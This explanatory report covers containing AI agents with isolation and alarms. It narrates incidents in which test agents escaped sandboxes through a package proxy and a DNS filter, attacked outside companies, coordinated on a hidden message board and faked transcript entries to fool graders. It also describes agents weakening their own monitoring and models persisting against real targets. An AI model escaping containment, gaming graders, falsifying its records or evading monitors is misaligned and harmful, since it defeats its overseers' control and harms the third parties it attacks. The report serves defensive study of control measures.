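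Developers can unintentionally select for misbehaviour that their monitors miss. Korbak and colleagues describe a kind of evolutionary pressure, in which developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training and, over several training runs, may end up favouring models whose reasoning doesn't trigger it. OpenAI notes a similar effect after release. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and improve later models until they pass, but the misbehaviour they miss doesn't get corrected this way.

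A developer can limit the problem by keeping some tests out of the process. OpenAI built two of its tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, after a reviewer had just refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the models met a warning or barrier in their environment, and Sol kept looking for a way past it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Nobody could have adjusted Astra to pass these tests, which makes the results more convincing. But if OpenAI uses the results to improve its next model, it will need new tests to judge that model fairly.

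### Waiting until no alarm could stop it

Babcock and colleagues describe an AI that avoids people's attention until it is confident that it is beyond their control. Bostrom called the change in behaviour that follows a treacherous turn. A capable system may have goals its developers would reject. If it acts on them early, it may set off a tripwire, and the developers can then retrain or delete it. It does better by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. A safe system would also behave well in every test, so running more tests of the same kind wouldn't tell the two apart.

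The argument holds only if the system has a goal that extends beyond its current task. The system must also expect that goal to survive further training, because otherwise waiting would achieve nothing. It must know roughly what the alarms can detect and be able to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. It must also keep its plan out of any reasoning or internal state that a monitor can read.

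The assumption about lasting goals has the least support in current models. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that seem to belong to a broader misaligned plan, and nothing has reached that level apart from false alarms and artificial tests. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being eager to finish the task and treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its current task, while its actions are being logged, isn't waiting for a better opportunity. But OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned plans largely in the chain of thought, so this evidence weakens as the reasoning becomes less revealing.

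Models sometimes take alarms into account. In one example from OpenAI's work on o3, the model considered breaking a rule but obeyed after reasoning that its developers would be able to see the violation. A model that obeys for this reason may stop when it believes nobody is watching. Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, also tried to evade monitoring in some tests simply because it knew the monitoring existed. However, such reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' coding conversations, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample.

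Current models aren't reliable at telling tests from real work. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models suspected a test in up to 23.5% of real cases. A system waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave would have to avoid the opposite mistake, taking a staged opportunity for a real one, every time. If it made this mistake once in 100,000 staged opportunities, developers who staged a million of them across many copies of the model would catch it about ten times. That estimate assumes that the mistakes are independent. If every staged opportunity had the same telltale flaw, the system might recognise them all. The developers would also have to notice that at least one of the ten was more than an ordinary error.

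Concealment may be the hardest requirement for now. A plan to escape human control would probably take a lot of reasoning, and Astra doesn't seem able to disguise reasoning it needs. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks involve plans that need a lot of reasoning, but they caution that some dangerous actions may need little. The range of such actions is also growing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

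## What happened in 2026 when isolation and alarms were tested

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and its staff and monitoring tools had noticed agents misbehaving several times since May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates most of these events, many to the minute, so readers can measure how long each warning went without an effective response.

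### The package service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tests. In each test, a model must attack a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own container, a kind of sandbox with separate files and tools. The agents had no direct route to the internet, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate with one another.

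An agent that works on code constantly needs to install packages, ready-made pieces of software that usually come from public websites. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that fetches packages from outside a network and stores them for users inside it. An agent could get a package from Artifactory without an outside connection of its own.

But Artifactory did have an outside connection, which made it an indirect path. It also had several zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them), and the agents found some of them. Many agents shared one login for the service and could see traces of each other's activity, so they could also leave messages there. OpenAI had sensibly set up the service to reduce direct contact with the internet and make installation more reliable, but this created a weakness because the isolation of a great many containers now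 depended on one complicated program.

The trouble began in training, with tasks that agents couldn't do. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through Artifactory, but left a file of its own there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory.

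Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the model's training to 11 June, when it could already read notes left by earlier models. OpenAI later found that the model's forbidden probing of its surroundings had increased over part of its training because the probing sometimes earned a reward. The leaky environment of May and June therefore probably contributed to the model's search for leaks in July.

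### Eight weeks of warnings

The table lists the main warnings and what OpenAI did about them. The last column shows the number of days until 20 July, when OpenAI says it began containment.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI reports none | 55 |
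| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of the research network | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call advice is that they needn't stop it | 23 |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after heavy agent activity makes Artifactory fail | Staff find that agents have administrator control, take the service offline and rebuild it | 15 |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | | 13 |
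| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts them off | 9 to 7 |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff start stopping ExploitGym runs that afternoon | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | Containment begins | 0 |

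OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting, and 23 from the June alert, to stop the runs. Its own event log shows staff beginning to stop runs on 19 July, which would make each delay a day shorter. Either way, the agents had far more time than they needed. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control in several computing clusters in under 13 hours.

All three automatic alerts came at a weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether that affected the response.

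### Why the warnings had so little effect

Most of OpenAI's delay in responding came from deciding what to do. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents in an evaluation were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the run continued.

OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so an agent scanning a network might have seemed to be doing its assigned task. Staff at Target may have mistaken a real alert for a false one, but staff at OpenAI knew that theirs was real and seem to have misjudged how serious it was. A lower false-alarm rate wouldn't have corrected that misjudgment, but a rule written beforehand might have, such as one requiring the run to stop after any contact with a machine outside the test, whatever the agent's reason.

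The on-call responders identified the message board nine days before staff rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. At the time of the rebuild, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or how much it mattered.

Within about a day, OpenAI had taken the compromised service offline, cancelled the agents' login details, blocked the flawed functions and started a new copy. It also reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. The new copy started at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew of, but the service still had an outside connection and the agents still had a reason to look for another flaw. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment.

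The response on 19 July was much faster, but still too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They then took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. Stopping runs automatically at the first alert might have prevented this, but false alarms would then have stopped runs too.

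Finding every copy of the model took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. They later found another saved version in use and stopped it on 29 July, nine days after containment began.

The staff can easily be judged too harshly in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it does not say how many other alerts its teams were handling in May and June. The decision of 27 June is easier to defend if it concerned one of 300 alerts that week rather than one of three.

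### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store material about their tests. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' login tokens exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's own report, counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 44% of them on 11 July. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. It found no damage to its customers' models, datasets or packages.

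Hugging Face detected the intrusion without any warning from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. Several signals together revealed the attack, and the security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. The agents had first stolen production credentials early on 11 July, so they were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

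That is a much better result than 55 days, but Hugging Face had an easier judgement to make than OpenAI, whose staff saw hacking in a place where they had told agents to hack. Nobody should be attacking a company's production machines, so once Hugging Face's staff recognised an attack, they had no reason to let it continue.

Hugging Face's alarms also had flaws. According to noze, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but their severity rating stayed too low and nobody connected them while it was under way. This seems to conflict with the first disclosure, which says that combining signals exposed the attack. Both accounts could be right if someone connected the signals only near the end. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

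When Hugging Face's investigators then asked other companies' commercial AI models to analyse the record of the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because the attack commands in them looked like an attempt to hack. The investigators used an open model on Hugging Face's own computers instead. Google's researchers had seen the same kind of false alarm with their classifier for cyberattacks.

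OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack almost by accident. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline), but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that staff had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover how far its agents had gone.

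### What 1,200 agents did on the message board

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board around that time, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

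Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and the practice programs in some of them may be impossible to break into in the required way. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

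Agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would read their records to check how they had got the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so mostly to learn how this check worked, so that they could get around it. OpenAI had never implemented the check.

The message board also made the agents more capable. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information, a risk that an agent working alone couldn't have taken. A developer that tests one agent at a time may therefore underestimate what a thousand can do if they find a way to communicate. This is also a reason to isolate agents from each other. An air gap around the whole cluster wouldn't have stopped them from communicating, because the message board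 was inside it.

An alarm on the board should have been easy to design because, unusually, harmful events greatly outnumbered harmless ones. The part of Artifactory's storage that served as the main board held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. On a first inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues thought that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the service. Even a daily count of new entries might have revealed that something was wrong.

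### Altered transcripts

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The faked entries showed a different command from the one the computer had run, or a false result. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

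All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. Some agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their records, but the researchers saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. They can't rule out subtler tampering, since a good enough fake would leave no trace. The practice was still new when the investigation period ended, so the low level of harm is weak evidence of what the agents might have done with another month.

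OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of commands affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI means only that agents didn't change the logs after the system had written them. Even then, an unaltered record of a false result would still mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

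Babcock and colleagues had asked for logs that the AI can't falsify, and these results support that requirement. Agents could reach part of the software that carried out their commands, so they could influence what it recorded.

The agents often described the tampering openly in their chain of thought and made no apparent effort to alter it. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer and seem to have assumed that it wouldn't read their reasoning. This is good evidence that monitoring the chain of thought could have exposed these particular agents. At the time, OpenAI used such monitoring mostly on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests.

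### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and list many limits to their work. By agreement, they covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The dates and reasons for the alarms therefore come from OpenAI alone.

They had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, but the agents also communicated elsewhere.

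The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and once described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have caught them.

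The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They add that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices.

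The counts of agents and messages are probably fairly reliable because the investigators could compare transcripts with the contents of the board. The investigators' explanations of the agents' behavior are less certain because they depend more on an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

### Anthropic's tests were connected all along

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had both believed the environments were sealed off, but a misunderstanding between them had left the machines with live internet access.

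| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did once the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Extracted credentials from one company and gained access to several hundred rows of its live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Suspected it was on the internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
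| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These models didn't need to break out because they already had internet access. Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they had no access and that everything was a simulation, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then took the date on the computers, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The models attacked because they were misled about the isolation, and the staff didn't check it for the same reason.

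Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right about the cause, since the connection was open before any model used it. It is less convincing about the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which realised in all four of its runs that the system was real and did not stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

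The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, so the longest delay was at least 85 days. No alarm at Anthropic had gone off, because nobody was monitoring the test logs in real time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Occasional manual checks would probably have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. An alarm on outside connections would have been far more useful. In an environment meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address means something is wrong, even if the model does nothing harmful with it. Like a decoy, such an alarm should rarely go off by mistake. Staff could also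 have tried to open a public website from inside the environment before each series of tests.

One outside tripwire did work. PyPI, the public site where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed it after about an hour. That was quick by most standards, but 15 systems had already run the code.

### Three later cases at OpenAI

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and asked an outside chatbot a question (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Computers inside a restricted network often still need DNS, so this looks like another case of a permitted service providing an indirect path out.

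OpenAI stopped the affected run and by 25 September had said that it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It reacted far more strongly than on 27 June, when agents had done more but the run continued. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

In October OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents had weakened their own monitoring. An air gap does not protect against this, because the agents could change the monitoring from where they already were. Keeping the monitoring on a separate computer, as with the honeychecker, would avoid the problem, but this is harder to do when the agents' job is to maintain the company's software.

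*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, November 2026) describes an internal research model whose proxy, its approved route out of the sandbox, had failed. The model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon's cloud services for a way to reach the internet. A different OpenAI model had tried to trick AI graders with fake notes.

Many of these cases began when something the agent needed was missing or broken. The agents in May lacked files, many of those in July had tasks that nobody had ever solved, and the November model had lost its proxy. Two of Anthropic's three models turned to real companies after they couldn't reach their practice targets. OpenAI also found that its models probed their surroundings more when tools or internet access didn't work as expected. Developers could treat a failed connection or an unusually long attempt at one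 task as an early warning, harmless in itself, and stop the agent or watch it more closely.

### Safeguards that were off by design

Both companies had run their hacking tests without the safeguards that protect their public products. They wanted to measure a model's full hacking ability, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests would have hidden it. This practice is reasonable only if the isolation holds, because the developer has removed other safeguards that might have stopped the model.

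After the incident, OpenAI claimed that its production safeguards would have detected it. It said its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe, and that in preliminary experiments its action reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

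These claims are plausible, but both companies made them after they knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's classifiers would have blocked many of the actions, but they didn't investigate this. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this setting, and the rate could be very high. A classifier that flags hacking would go off throughout a hacking test, even for agents that followed the rules, so staff couldn't use it to identify the ones that were escaping. The action reviewer and the chain-of-thought monitor are more promising because they can flag actions outside the permitted target.

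Even an accurate alert would have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June. OpenAI had already had two weeks to stop the agents, and a page on 9 or 10 July would have given it about another day.

OpenAI also reports that its production instructions and tools can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, though this is a crude estimate. Seven agents would have done much less than 700, but a single agent found the first working credentials, and another started the main message board.

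### Causes, gaps and alarms

The table assumes a physical gap around the whole test environment, which staff have confirmed by tracing its connections. Hugging Face has its own row because it had to defend a public service.

| Case | Cause | Would a physical gap have prevented it? | Did an alarm fire, and did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May–July | A package service with unknown flaws became an indirect path | Yes for the internet access and the attack on Hugging Face; no for the message board or the attacks on internal systems | Yes, several times; staff repaired the service on 5 July but began stopping the runs only on 19 July |
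| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Exposed user credentials, flaws in how it processed datasets, and accounts with too much access | Not practical, since the service has to be public | Yes; staff cut off access on 13 July |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Test machines that both companies believed were isolated had internet access | Yes | None at Anthropic; PyPI removed the malicious package after about an hour |
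| OpenAI's DNS case, 20 September | An agent got past a DNS filter | Yes | Unclear what alerted staff; OpenAI stopped the run |
| OpenAI's weakened monitoring, disclosed in October | Agents could change their own monitoring | No | No automatic stop ended either run |
| OpenAI's failed proxy, reported on 6 November | A model looked for another way out when its approved route failed | Yes, it would have left no route to find | Unclear |

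## Using isolation and alarms together

Even a physical gap would have left OpenAI's agents free to use their message board and attack internal systems in July 2026. Only an alarm and a quick response could have limited that part of the damage. Developers who want both measures need to design them together, because each affects how well the other works.

### What isolation does to an alarm

An isolated network has few legitimate outgoing connections, so an alarm on outgoing connections gives far fewer false warnings. The earlier example had a million events a day, ten of them harmful. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 gave warnings that were correct only 1% of the time. Suppose those events are outgoing connections, and the operator removes every route to the outside. The only harmless attempts left might be 20 a day from programs that check for updates or the correct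 time. If the ten harmful attempts continue, an alarm that goes off at every attempt gives correct warnings a third of the time. Staff can raise that share by turning off the update checks.

Isolation may cause agents to make more attempts to get past the barrier, since OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more when internet access didn't work. A stricter barrier could therefore produce more genuine alarms, many of them from agents that are only trying to finish a task.

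Isolation makes it harder to get an alarm to someone who can respond. A monitor on a fully isolated network can't send a message to an engineer's phone. It can stop the system itself, alert someone in the room or use a one-way link, but any link may carry other information too. If an AI could switch a warning lamp on and off once a second, it could send a 256-bit key to a watching camera in just over four minutes. A lamp that stays on until a person resets it could send only one bit per reset. The 2022 LessWrong post *how do we align an agi without getting socially engineered* applies similar reasoning to tools for inspecting a model, arguing that each new channel between researchers and a capable AI gives it another chance to manipulate them, and that the expected harm may exceed the scientific benefit.

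Staff also have to carry in new detection rules and decoys by hand, so alarms go out of date as security patches do. A language model used as a monitor has to run inside the gap, on the developer's own computers. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggested in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that language models could read network logs continuously, because there is too much for people to read. He added that such systems can still be quite unreliable.

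Some kinds of isolation also block outside monitoring. Confidential computing uses hardware to stop a computer's main operating software from reading a virtual machine's memory, which can protect model weights from a dishonest cloud company. But an attacker may still break into the virtual machine through its network services. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on inspecting such machines, points out that a conventional monitor outside the virtual machine can't detect the attacker stealing the weights or altering the model's answers.

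### Layers that fail together

The chance that two measures both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If a sandbox and an alarm each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the alarm fails in half of the cases where the sandbox has failed, both fail together 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time. Each measure still fails 10% of the time overall, so a developer who tested them separately wouldn't notice the difference.

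Adding layers helps much less when one event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, can disable them all. Let *c* be the chance of such an event. If each of *n* layers otherwise fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 10%.

| Chance of a shared failure | Two layers | Three layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
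| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.000001% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

If the layers have a 2% chance of a shared failure, going from three layers to eight hardly helps, while halving that chance nearly halves the total risk. RAND's eight layers for SL5 are therefore worth the expense only if they are independent.

The attacker's skill also links the failures, even if the measures share no parts, because a model good enough to break a sandbox may also be better at fooling a monitor. Suppose that half of the models under test are weak and get past each measure 1% of the time, while the other half are strong and get past each one 19% of the time. The average is still 10%, but both measures fail together 1.8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

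Shared credentials are a common cause of dependent failures. OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for the package service. On 19 July, agents reached a store of secrets that held the package service's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. One break-in exposed part of the barrier and part of the alarm, although OpenAI's timeline lists no attempt to use those credentials to switch the monitoring off.

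Ordinary containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so one kernel flaw can break the isolation of all of them and expose any monitor running on that machine. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

Monitors that run inside the environment they watch are especially vulnerable, because an agent that takes over the environment can take over the monitor too. One safeguard can also obstruct another. Willison (2026) describes a test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code's action reviewer let a malicious program start. In a few runs, the reviewer then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the program.

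### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a computer designed from the start to hold a hostile AI. It is built around a hypervisor, the software that normally divides a computer into virtual machines and controls what each can reach. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor shares parts such as memory caches with the programs it supervises, and a program can sometimes infer what the hypervisor is doing from changes in its own speed. Guillotine gives the hypervisor and the model separate processor cores and separate memory. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so the model couldn't read or alter the hypervisor even if all the software on the model's cores were compromised.

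The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read its memory, run it one step at a time or cut its power. They can also lock the model's memory so that it can't add new program code, which is meant to prevent it from improving itself.

All the model's input and output go through monitored interfaces called ports. To use a network or disk, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and contacts the device only if the request seems reasonable. The hypervisor logs the exchange. It also limits how often the model can signal it, so that the model can't disable it with a flood of requests.

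A misbehaviour detector reads this information and can raise an alarm. The response can go through six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal monitoring |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but stays switched on, so that staff can examine it |
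| Offline | The cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a reversible way |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

The software can move the model to a stricter isolation level by itself, but never to a looser one. Seven administrators can also change the level by vote. Loosening the isolation takes five votes and tightening it takes three, so an AI would need to persuade five administrators either to gain more freedom or to block a restriction. If it had a 20% chance of persuading each one independently, it would succeed about 0.5% of the time. That figure depends heavily on independence, and seven colleagues who read the same argument and discuss it may well all change their minds together.

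Guillotine also handles the problem of getting an alarm out. The hypervisor and the administrators' console regularly exchange a short signal, called a heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline, so an AI can't gain time by cutting the connection. But a faulty cable would also take the system offline.

The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as air-gapped. By the strict definition, it isn't air-gapped during normal operation, because the standard level allows monitored connections to outside networks.

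Nobody appears to have built Guillotine, and the proposal contains no performance measurements. Models run mostly on graphics chips, which Guillotine would also put behind monitored ports, so the slowdown could be large. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is free of certain bugs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says such a proof may be possible for a small hypervisor, but warns of difficult trade-offs between security and performance. A proof also wouldn't establish which requests are reasonable. The proposal largely leaves that judgement to the detector, whose design it doesn't specify, and a model that the detector never flags would stay at the standard level of isolation.

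*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of a more modest design. It puts an agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, with hardware protecting each from the other and from the rest of the computer. The supervisor checks and logs every file and network request, and keeps the user's credentials where the agent can't read them. If the agent takes over the supervisor, an outside record still reveals any change to earlier log entries.

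Abdollahi and colleagues tested the prototype's functions in an emulator and estimated its speed on a small development board. File access and short network messages were less than 15% slower, while network capacity fell by at least half. These tests don't measure how long the prototype would contain a capable agent that was trying to get out. Airlock also can't determine the intent behind a permitted request, and its guarantees don't cover physical attacks or every covert channel.

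### What OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident also relies on independent layers. Virtual machines confine high-risk code, and separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole computing cluster limit its connections. An agent that takes over its sandbox should still face the outer controls, which it has no permission to change. High-risk work may use a service that stores copies of web pages but may not reach the internet directly or through another service. OpenAI calls the layers independent but doesn't say whether they have different administrators or software from different suppliers.

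For alarms, OpenAI said it was adding sensors on individual machines and "deception-based tripwires", which are decoys. It gave no details of the decoys. It was also adding automatic probes that act as an alarm on the barrier itself by regularly testing whether the controls still work. OpenAI argues that one inspection isn't enough, because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap.

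The new rules for responding to alerts may matter most. OpenAI wants its chain-of-thought monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If staff can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the work. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run on 27 June.

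The two limits add up to an hour. On 19 July, agents read the stored secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, so a pause within an hour might have prevented much of this. But an agent can read a single password in far less than an hour. OpenAI was working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. It was also developing a way to stop every run of a given type, agent or task at once, which would have helped in July, when staff took until the 29th to find the last copy of the model.

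OpenAI listed most of these measures as changes it had made, but described several as still under development. Its August report includes after-the-fact checks of its monitoring and production safeguards, but no test results for the network layers, the decoys or the shutdown tool. The DNS case in September was an unplanned test of the new approach. An agent still got a message out, but OpenAI stopped the run. It isn't clear whether both network layers were in place for that run.

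### Is isolation enough?

Many security practitioners regard the July incident as an ordinary security failure with a fairly ordinary remedy. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such a test should be run "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Luta Security points out that the only barrier between the model and the internet was one vulnerable package proxy. Another practitioner, Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way, and that the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

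Sandboxes vary widely in how firmly they enforce their limits. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scale of enforcement from 0 to 4. At 1, a program can ignore the restriction, while at 4 the limit is part of the sandbox's structure.

The case for a physical gap is that it works regardless of the model's goals, so nobody has to measure them first. Training a model to behave well only makes bad behaviour less likely. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, writes that security engineers wouldn't accept a fix for a database flaw that worked 99.99% of the time. At that rate, the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed would have included about 14 failures. Better software barriers may not be enough either. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded from trials with the model GPT-5.6-Cyber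 that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

Others hold that containment only gives people time to work on the model's own aims. Yampolskiy took this view earlier, as did Babcock and colleagues. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies it to catastrophic incidents. Containment halts such an incident, but if people relax it before they have removed the threat, they face the same threat again. OpenAI had a similar experience on a much smaller scale in July. It repaired the package service and resumed its tests, and the agents soon got out again.

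This argument becomes stronger once a company deploys its model, because customers pay for an AI that can do things. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic argues that companies give up more and more by not using agents. An air gap during testing doesn't protect people from the same model after its release.

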